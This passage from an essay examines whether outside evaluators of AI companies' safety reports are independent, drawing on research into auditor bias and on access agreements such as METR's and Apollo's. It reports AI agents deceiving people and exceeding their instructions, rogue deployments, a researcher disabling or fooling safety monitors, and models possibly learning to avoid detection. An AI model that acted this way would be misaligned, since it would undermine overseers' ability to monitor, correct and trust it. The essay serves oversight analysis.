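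The report also contains evidence that it was not written simply to reassure people. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had disclosed a good deal of alarming information it could have withheld, and his opinion of the company improved somewhat. Anthropic revealed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring.

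Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, by Mowshowitz's account "quite a lot". METR had uncovered this kind of problem in 2025 by asking questions. Its reappearance shows that finding and admitting a fault doesn't necessarily fix it, although this time Anthropic described the fault in its own report.

Authors can be candid about problems and still give them too little weight. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. Readers can check for this by listing a report's concessions and looking for the effect of each on the final rating. In at least one case, Anthropic did adjust its rating, raising the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it was uncertain about the claims that supported the lower rating.

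Anthropic also had its model Claude review the report, and published the result. Claude's review raised one of Mowshowitz's concerns, which was whether the company could trust alignment tests when it knew in advance what they would measure. Claude has no salary or shares to lose, but Anthropic trained it, and the report was about the safety of closely related models. If training had left them all with the same blind spot, Claude might not notice it.

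## Whether outside reviewers are less biased

An outside reviewer is not trying to launch the model, but the company may be paying her, or she may need its permission to see the next one. She may also have learned which dangers to worry about from the same people who taught the company's staff, and so miss what they miss. Financial auditors and factory pollution auditors were paid by the companies they audited long before AI evaluators were, and researchers have tested how much this distorts their audits.

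### Auditors who believe their clients

Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, tested whether auditors who favour a client know that they are doing so. Participants read the same information about a company for sale and played the buyer, the seller or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors gave a public valuation and also a private one, which the researchers rewarded for accuracy. The private valuations still favoured the auditors' clients, so the auditors seem to have believed what they reported rather than only adjusting the public figure to please the client.

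Auditors' bias towards their clients can be large. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment in which auditors working for a company's seller privately valued it about 30% higher than auditors working for the buyer did. The article also reports a test in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the audited company had hired them, and the other half imagined that they had been hired by a company doing business with it. Although the client was imaginary, the first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules.

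If this carries over to AI, an evaluator paid by a company could overrate the safety of its models without lying or realising it. In the sale, each side had an auditor, so anyone who compared the two valuations could see the gap, but the people a dangerous model might harm have no evaluator of their own.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued that conflicts of interest usually compromise auditors' judgment gradually, without a bribe and without the auditor having to decide to be dishonest. They called this "moral seduction". American companies chose and paid their auditors, could dismiss them, and often bought consulting from the same firms. An auditor in this position gives the client the benefit of the doubt on something small. Next year's accounts build on this year's, so objecting later would mean admitting an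 earlier mistake. The auditor also knows the client's managers personally, but not the investors who rely on the audit.

The evidence for this part of the argument is mostly historical, because short experiments can't test an influence that builds up over years. But that evidence suggests that an evaluator's tenth report for a company needs closer checking than the first, even though the evaluator knows the company much better by then.

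### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence about working auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own outside auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the original one.

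| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a fee it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Back-checks | No routine repeat measurements | Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year, based on the back-checks |

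Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. When the researchers had the chimneys measured again, 59% of the factories exceeded it. So the auditors had wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 factories. Their figures tended to fall just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the factories that had polluted most. The more accurate audits led to these cuts, presumably because factory owners expected the regulator to act on the reports.

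Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Every auditor in the trial was an outsider to the factories they audited, so being an outsider had not been enough to make them accurate.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The trial is also better evidence about lying than about motivated reasoning. Someone who sincerely misreads an instrument is unlikely to keep getting figures just under a legal limit, and the fees under the old system were often too low to pay for proper measurements. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, found a bias in their experiments that the auditors didn't seem to recognise. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally should reduce both lying and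 unrecognised bias, because the auditor no longer has a client to please.

Back-checks work less well for some AI safety judgements. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of hacking tests, much as the technical staff remeasured the chimneys. But checking a claim that a model is "very unlikely" to have hidden goals would mean judging the same evidence again, and the second evaluator could make the same mistake as the first.

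### Who pays the evaluators of AI models

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It relies on donors. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to its tax filing (CNBC, 2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

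But METR still needs things that only the companies can give it. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and free use of some computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to worry about what happens after an unfavourable report, as well as who paid for it.

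In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and its nonprofit partner, Redwood Research, changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they told readers that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

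Their reason was good, since companies that stop inviting investigators will be investigated less. But Moore and colleagues would also expect a gradual slide to start with small concessions made for good reasons. Unlike the auditors in the 2010 experiments, METR and Redwood noticed the pressure and disclosed it. This lets readers allow for it, which they can't do when an evaluator hasn't noticed the pressure.

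A grant can link an evaluator to an AI company even if the company has never paid it. Apollo Research began on philanthropic grants, including some from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Other evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August. A donor or investor with a stake in an AI company doesn't necessarily influence what an evaluator finds.

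David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. An evaluator that relies on donations can also have a motive to exaggerate danger, because people who fund research on catastrophic AI risks may give less if the risks turn out to be small. METR's record doesn't suggest a strong bias in that direction, since it twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low, and it withdrew or softened objections when the company answered them. But we would expect the same record from an evaluator that wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so we can't tell from it whether METR is biased in the company's favour.

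### Why Anthropic chose Accenture

Accenture, which Anthropic named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, has much closer commercial ties to the company than METR does. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell and install Anthropic's products, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture has more people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than any other customer. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

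On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from a group of evaluators that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. Under those conditions, an evaluator should not belong to or answer to an AI company, should not accept payment that depends on its findings, and "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to violate the last condition. Neither company's press release mentioned a possible conflict, according to NPR.

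The evaluators behind the letter had an interest in its conditions, which would exclude some of their largest competitors, though that doesn't make the conditions wrong. US rules on conflicts of interest are stricter for financial auditors. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months, because the firm had audited the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants installed and helped to market PeopleSoft's products. The rule forbids such relationships, so the regulator did not have to prove that this one had distorted an audit.

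Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm helps companies and governments in many industries to use AI, and would bring that understanding to the evaluations. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to lead the work. On payment, Anthropic said that the work was important and urgent, and that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the long term it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can evaluate other developers.

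These reasons do more to explain why Anthropic is paying an evaluator than why it is paying a business partner. But it might have had trouble finding a large firm without such a tie. Two of the biggest accounting firms, Deloitte and PwC, also have partnerships with it. Anthropic says the Deloitte agreement makes Claude available to more than 470,000 people, and it plans to train and certify 30,000 PwC staff under the PwC agreement. A rule against commercial ties would therefore leave mostly small nonprofits such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time employees. They may not have enough staff to work continuously inside several companies.

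Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI, announced a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That gives it less reason to favour Anthropic over its main rival. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to hope that both companies' models are safe.

A month after choosing Accenture, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that losing Anthropic's business would hardly threaten it, so it could probably meet this standard and still break the letter's condition.

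A firm's size is not much protection, however. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron, the energy company whose false accounts led to its collapse the following year, and about $27 million from other work for it. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office that did the audit, whose partners made many of the decisions. For the same reason, Accenture's total revenue is a poor guide to the pressure on an evaluator at Faculty. It would be more useful to know who sets that evaluator's pay, and whether the managers responsible for selling Claude have any say in it.

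### Reviewers who miss the same faults

A reviewer with no financial tie to the company can still share its assumptions. Suppose two reviewers each miss a particular fault 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the figure is higher:

probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that each reviewer misses the fault, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for no connection to 1 when they always miss the same things. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of the two results is the probability that both miss minus p², and the variance of each is p(1 − p). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

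| Correlation between misses | Both miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 + 0 × 0.24 = 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% |
| 1 | 0.16 + 1 × 0.24 = 40% |

If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second will miss 70% of the faults the first missed, and together they will miss 28% of all faults (0.4 × 0.7). A second reviewer who missed 60% of faults, but independently of the first, would be more useful even though she would miss more on her own, because the two together would miss only 24% (0.4 × 0.6).

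Reviewers' misses can correlate even if the reviewers don't talk to one another or want the same result. Suppose half of all faults are of a kind that everyone in the field knows to look for, and each reviewer misses 5% of these. The other half are unfamiliar, and each reviewer misses 75% of them. Each reviewer then misses 40% of all faults, and two reviewers both miss about 28%. Adding a third with the same training reduces this only to about 21%. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only about 6% (0.4³).

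AI evaluators have much in common with the people they evaluate. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR works out of a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used to lead policy research at OpenAI (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

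Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise and that, as a result, "their careers have crossed" with those of company staff. A reviewer who has never worked near a frontier model may miss faults because she doesn't understand the model. If she missed more than 70% of them, she would be no better as a second reviewer than the insider's former colleague in the example, even if she were completely independent.

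Nobody seems to have measured how strongly the errors of outside evaluators and company staff correlate. Their errors don't overlap completely, since METR's questions about the pilot sabotage report uncovered a problem that the internal reviewers had missed. But both groups accepted the report's conclusion. They may both have been right, or they may have shared a mistaken assumption about what a dangerous model would look like, and no later event has shown which.

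Shared assumptions probably matter most where the evidence is unclear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence METR saw as having several plausible interpretations. If a METR evaluator and an Anthropic researcher both choose the interpretation that most people in their field would find natural, their agreement is little evidence that the interpretation is correct.

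A company could estimate the correlation by also giving external reviewers the test with 40 planted errors. Suppose an internal and an external reviewer each miss 16 of the errors. If their misses were independent, they would have about six in common. If they had 11 in common, the correlation would be about 0.5, though with only 40 errors the estimate would be rough.

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but many of its staff come from the same small community as the people they review. Accenture has a commercial motive, but its consultants have watched ordinary businesses use AI and may notice failures that neither METR nor Anthropic would think of. Using both could be better than using either alone, if each writes its conclusions before reading the other's. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel pointed out to NPR that universities and government agencies could also act as evaluators. Some of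 their staff have no history with AI companies.

### What audit laws change

Under a voluntary system, a company can choose its evaluator, negotiate the terms and stop when it likes. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries from January 2028, MINT Research reports.

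Under SB 315, the developer still commissions the audit, which normally means that it chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's old system was similar. The state required outside audits, but most of the factories that broke the limit on particulates still passed. SB 315's audits may turn out much better, since AI companies face more public attention than a dye factory does, and an audit firm risks its reputation if a client it has approved causes a disaster. Still, a legal duty to have an audit doesn't by itself remove the auditor's reason to please the client.

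Letting a company choose its auditor can bias the result even if no individual auditor is biased. Suppose a company's safety practices are borderline, and each auditor has a 20% chance of judging them adequate. If the company can sound out five auditors and hire the most favourable, and the auditors judge independently, the chance that at least one will approve is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the auditor is assigned at random, the chance of approval is 20%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

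Some proposed laws would give the government a larger role. Fathom proposes that the government license private groups, called "independent verification organisations", to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without public oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The federal FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, includes independent verification organisations. California has enacted a framework for them and a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

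If the government is willing to withdraw licences, a licensed evaluator has something to lose by approving a dangerous company. Unless the law also says who selects and pays evaluators, they will still have a reason to keep their clients happy. The licensing body would need its own experts to recognise a bad evaluation, and they would probably come from the same small field as the evaluators.

The United States adopted a compromise after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. The company still pays for its audit, but its executives no longer control the auditor's appointment, and the inspections partly serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose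 a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

A common fund would be closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the frontier companies pool their money in an "AI Assessment Fund", and Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding to its present arrangement. If the companies controlled the fund, they could still reduce its budget after a run of unwelcome reports, so a law would have to fix their contributions. Someone other than the company under review would also have to choose the evaluator. Random assignment would be the fairest method, but it needs several capable evaluators, and a field this small may not have them for every kind of test.

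## What an outside reviewer needs to see

An outside reviewer with no reason to please a company can still judge only what the company lets her see. Different records contain different evidence of motivated reasoning, so the kind of access matters as well as the amount.

| What the reviewer can see | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The published report | Gaps between the evidence and the conclusion | Tests and checks the authors left out |
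| Full test logs | One-sided checking and early stopping | Why the team checked what it did |
| Earlier drafts and standards | Criteria that changed after the results | Changes people agreed on before anyone wrote them down |
| Free conversation with staff | Doubts that nobody raised during the review | Biases that all the staff share |
| Several companies | Habits peculiar to one company | Biases that all the companies share |

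The invented team reported a score of 49.5%, just under its threshold of 50%. A reviewer might learn from the published report only that the model had solved 47 of 95 sound tasks. She could see from the test logs that the team had inspected all 52 solved tasks and none of the 48 failed ones. Dated drafts could show whether the team had planned to inspect only the solved tasks before it saw the score. An engineer might mention that he had suggested checking the failed tasks and then dropped the idea. If she had worked inside other companies, she would know whether their teams inspect every task.

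### Gaps in published reports

Some gaps between a company's conclusions and its evidence are visible to anyone who reads its published reports. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares the conclusions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew about their models with the test results they published.

OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which would make them High under its framework. On three of the four tests it reported, its model o3 equalled or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why it still judged o3 to be below High, or what result would have changed that judgement. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below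 its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly did not say which tests this judgement depended on.

The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not said how many would count as sufficient. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, though the company had not published a threshold either.

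A company that leaves out its reasons may still have good ones, and Stein-Perlman allowed that some of the companies' choices might be justified. The reports also date from the first half of 2025, before Anthropic began publishing risk reports with numbered claims. But if a company never says what score would worry it, a reader can't tell whether a higher score would have changed its conclusion.

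Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly, for example by withholding tools that a real user would have. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable.

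Errors like these make a model look safer than it is, as we would expect from motivated reasoning. But Stein-Perlman described the examples as cherry-picked, so this pattern is not evidence of bias. To find out whether a company's errors tend to make its models look safer than they are, someone would have to check a random sample of its tests, including unpublished ones.

### Logs, drafts and conversations

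With full logs, a reviewer can recalculate a score instead of accepting the company's choice of method. In its test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A reviewer with the logs could have found this difference before the company reported it.

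Anthropic made the opposite change. It had planned to give models ten attempts at each AI research task and count a single success as a pass, because a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved easily. It later gave them only one attempt. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 20% of tasks with one attempt and 89% with ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Ten attempts also cost more than one, so Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason for the change. Its drafts might show whether anyone knew how much the change would lower scores.

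Stein-Perlman found another change by comparing two published reports. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that models now did so well on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, that the test could no longer rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic said that its models were below the threshold on this test and did not mention the earlier statement. Anyone can compare the reports, but a reviewer would need access to Anthropic's staff and records to learn why the statement was left out.

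For some questions, a reviewer also needs records of how the company trained the model. For example, a model that always lets its operators shut it down during a test may be generally obedient, or the company may have trained it on that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, has argued that only training data and test logs can settle which is true, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

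The need for training records may grow as models appear to behave better. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) wrote that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that no ordinary pre-release test could rule this out. Apollo Research has argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

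By talking to staff, a reviewer can learn which of these records to open. For its 2025 review, METR interviewed Anthropic's employees and also sent written questions. An engineer who says "we never looked at the failed tasks" can save a reviewer weeks of reading logs. But if everyone on the team believes those tasks were sound, nobody will think to mention them.

### Comparing four companies

A company's staff can rarely compare its habits with those of its rivals, because companies keep their methods secret from one another. METR (2025) planned to assess each developer as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry.

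METR published the first of these, its *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026. For the report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main question was whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

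The comparison helped METR separate problems common to the industry from differences between companies. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when a task was hard. An employee who saw only one company's models might have blamed that company's training. But the monitoring systems were "of variable quality", and staff at a company with poor monitoring might not realise that other companies had better systems.

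METR got some of its evidence from inside Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent weeks playing the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Judging the risk fairly requires both findings, and a reviewer biased for or against Anthropic could have reported only the one that suited them.

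METR could also choose when to make its assessment instead of waiting for a launch. If it repeated the exercise regularly, it could compare how a company judges similar evidence when a release is near and when none is planned. This would help show whether the company's wish to release affects its judgement.

Comparing companies won't reveal a bias they all have. All four gain from releasing their models, so if each repeats tests with worrying results and accepts reassuring ones, the practice will look normal. METR may also share some of their assumptions. Redwood Research argues in a blog post that METR's report, like Anthropic's own assessments, depends on claims that existing tests would reliably have found a problem if there had been one. In Redwood's view, neither tests of models' abilities nor exercises in which auditors look for planted misbehaviour strongly support those claims.

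### Taking the company's word

METR had more access for its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report than for any of its earlier evaluations. Even so, it said it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. It expected verification to become more important over time.

An answer given in good faith can still be wrong. Anthropic staff first told METR that training had put "negligible" pressure on the model's reasoning. This was wrong, but if they believed it, they were answering in good faith, as METR assumed. Someone who believes an answer because it is convenient would also be answering in good faith. So a reviewer who wants to detect motivated reasoning needs to check answers against records, even when nobody suspects a lie.

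*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how far an audit depends on the company's word. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the organisation.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all developers of frontier AI.

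- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

- AAL-3 is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. Brundage and colleagues want governments, companies and donors to fund research and trials to make it so.

- AAL-4 isn't feasible yet either. At this level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their findings.

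METR's 2025 review was far from AAL-4, since METR said a dishonest developer could have got round it. Such a label would help readers because "independently reviewed" can describe anything from reading a finished report to searching the company's files. But a high level would not by itself mean that auditors had looked for motivated reasoning. They could confirm that every test result was genuine without asking why the team stopped testing when it did.

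Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company makes its safety decisions, including its governance records, and to set their own criteria rather than rely only on the company's. Audits would cover harmful misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusion. Each finding would state the conditions under which it held and would expire when they changed, which should make it harder for staff to treat an old approval as the baseline for a new model.

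Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit if companies had to buy or accept more audits. That is a reason to look closely at how much auditing the paper recommends, but it has less bearing on the point that readers need to know how much an auditor accepted without checking.

### What OpenAI agreed to show

Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI. The agreements it announced on 16 November 2026 go further, because they let outsiders examine training and internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers the work of four organisations:

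- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would detect this.

- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they process information, will look for problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. It also expects to test the monitoring system.

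- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". OpenAI is paying Apollo and Goodfire but not METR or Transluce.

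Apollo is to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see code, training data, and records of what models wrote and which actions training rewarded, and it can question unfinished versions of the models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access covers only the claims, models and periods the two organisations have agreed on.

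These limits make sense for a four-month project, but they would make it hard to detect drift. Someone confined to recent models can't easily see whether OpenAI now accepts behaviour that it would have treated as a warning two years ago. Apollo's four claims are also about how the models behave, while motivated reasoning affects how people judge that behaviour. If Apollo and OpenAI's staff reach different conclusions from the same evidence, the disagreement will be worth investigating, but it won't by itself reveal a motive. Transluce's 2027 study comes closest to examining OpenAI's judgement, because it will examine how test results are used in the release decision.

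### Interviews, redactions and publication

Apollo can suggest people for its approved list of employees, but OpenAI chooses them, and follow-up questions about confidential information go through OpenAI. This selection could affect what Apollo hears, even if OpenAI sensibly chooses staff who know the relevant work. Suppose 5% of staff have an unspoken doubt about a model. If Apollo interviewed 20 people chosen at random, it would have a 64% chance of meeting at least one person with that doubt (1 − 0.95²⁰). If OpenAI preferred people it found reliable, even without meaning to exclude doubters, the share on the list might be only 1%, and the chance would fall to 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

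Apollo can't publish employees' statements without OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence. This rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one person's mistaken impression, and it restricts Apollo less when Apollo has the relevant records. If an employee says that a team stopped testing after the first reassuring result, Apollo could confirm this from the logs and publish it. But if an employee says that several colleagues had doubts and kept quiet, there may be no record of it, and Apollo could then publish the statement only if OpenAI confirmed an unwelcome fact about itself.

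When OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions. If Apollo also reported how many requests OpenAI granted and how many it declined, readers could see how often this rule applied.

OpenAI can withhold data if sharing them would be technically impractical, create a security risk or expose trade secrets. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report. It has agreed not to do either just because a finding is unfavourable. This should prevent open censorship, but an employee who sincerely believes that an embarrassing log is also a security risk could withhold it without breaking the rule. People are poor judges of their own motives, so it would be safer for someone with no stake in the finding to decide disputed cases. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will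 at least have access to the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly.

The terms are better in some ways than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research for a trial that summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the trial.

| | METR and Redwood, July–August | Apollo, from November's agreement |
|---|---|---|
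| People and time | One researcher from each, for three weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Full report | 61 pages, which OpenAI received | Open to the board committee |
| Public report | A broad summary | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | Evaluators could not disclose them independently | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

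Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess. *Audit Cards* (2025), which drew on 28 earlier works about evaluating AI, recommends that a report state who the auditor was, what the audit covered, what methods and access were used, how the integrity of the process was protected and who reviewed the result. Readers can then tell whether the auditor looked for a problem and found none or was unable to look. Outsiders may still be unable to reproduce Apollo's reasoning if OpenAI removes the evidence behind it.

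### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI said that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord, which it and other AI companies had signed on 29 September, but did not mention Altman's promise. CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have an independent external auditor assess whether their internal controls worked. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the new programme met the accord, but said it did not meet Altman's promise.

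Critics object most to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly retreating from.

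Internal messages are especially useful for detecting motivated reasoning. In the case of the 100 tasks, the logs would show which tasks the team inspected, the drafts might show when it decided to inspect them, and the team's messages could show why. Someone might have written "47 would get us under", or might have pointed out, weeks before the test, that earlier models had cheated by finding leaked answers. People write messages before they know which decisions a reviewer will question, whereas in an interview they can explain a decision in whatever way now seems best.

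OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It expects to deepen these relationships and use what it learns to help develop best practices. It also said assessors can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of settled standards explains only part of the gap, because there were none in September either, when Altman made his promise. Apollo had, however, published its own principles for embedded evaluations on 30 September. A cautious first trial is a reasonable way to find out what works, and no law required OpenAI to hold one. If the company said when it would review the approved list and the ban on reading messages, outsiders could more easily judge whether it is building towards employee-like access or retreating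 from it.

Anthropic describes the access it gives METR as employee-level, and by October METR's staff there had offices and company hardware. That access has since led METR to publish an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and the assessment worried some people in the field. As described, METR's access at Anthropic is broader than Apollo's at OpenAI. Still, offices and hardware don't guarantee that an evaluator can read internal messages or choose whom to interview. "Employee-level" is also imprecise, because employees don't all see the same things. Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its risk reports to some staff and a lightly redacted version to others. Readers would learn more from a list of the records an evaluator can open than from either company's description of the access.

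### What wider access would cost

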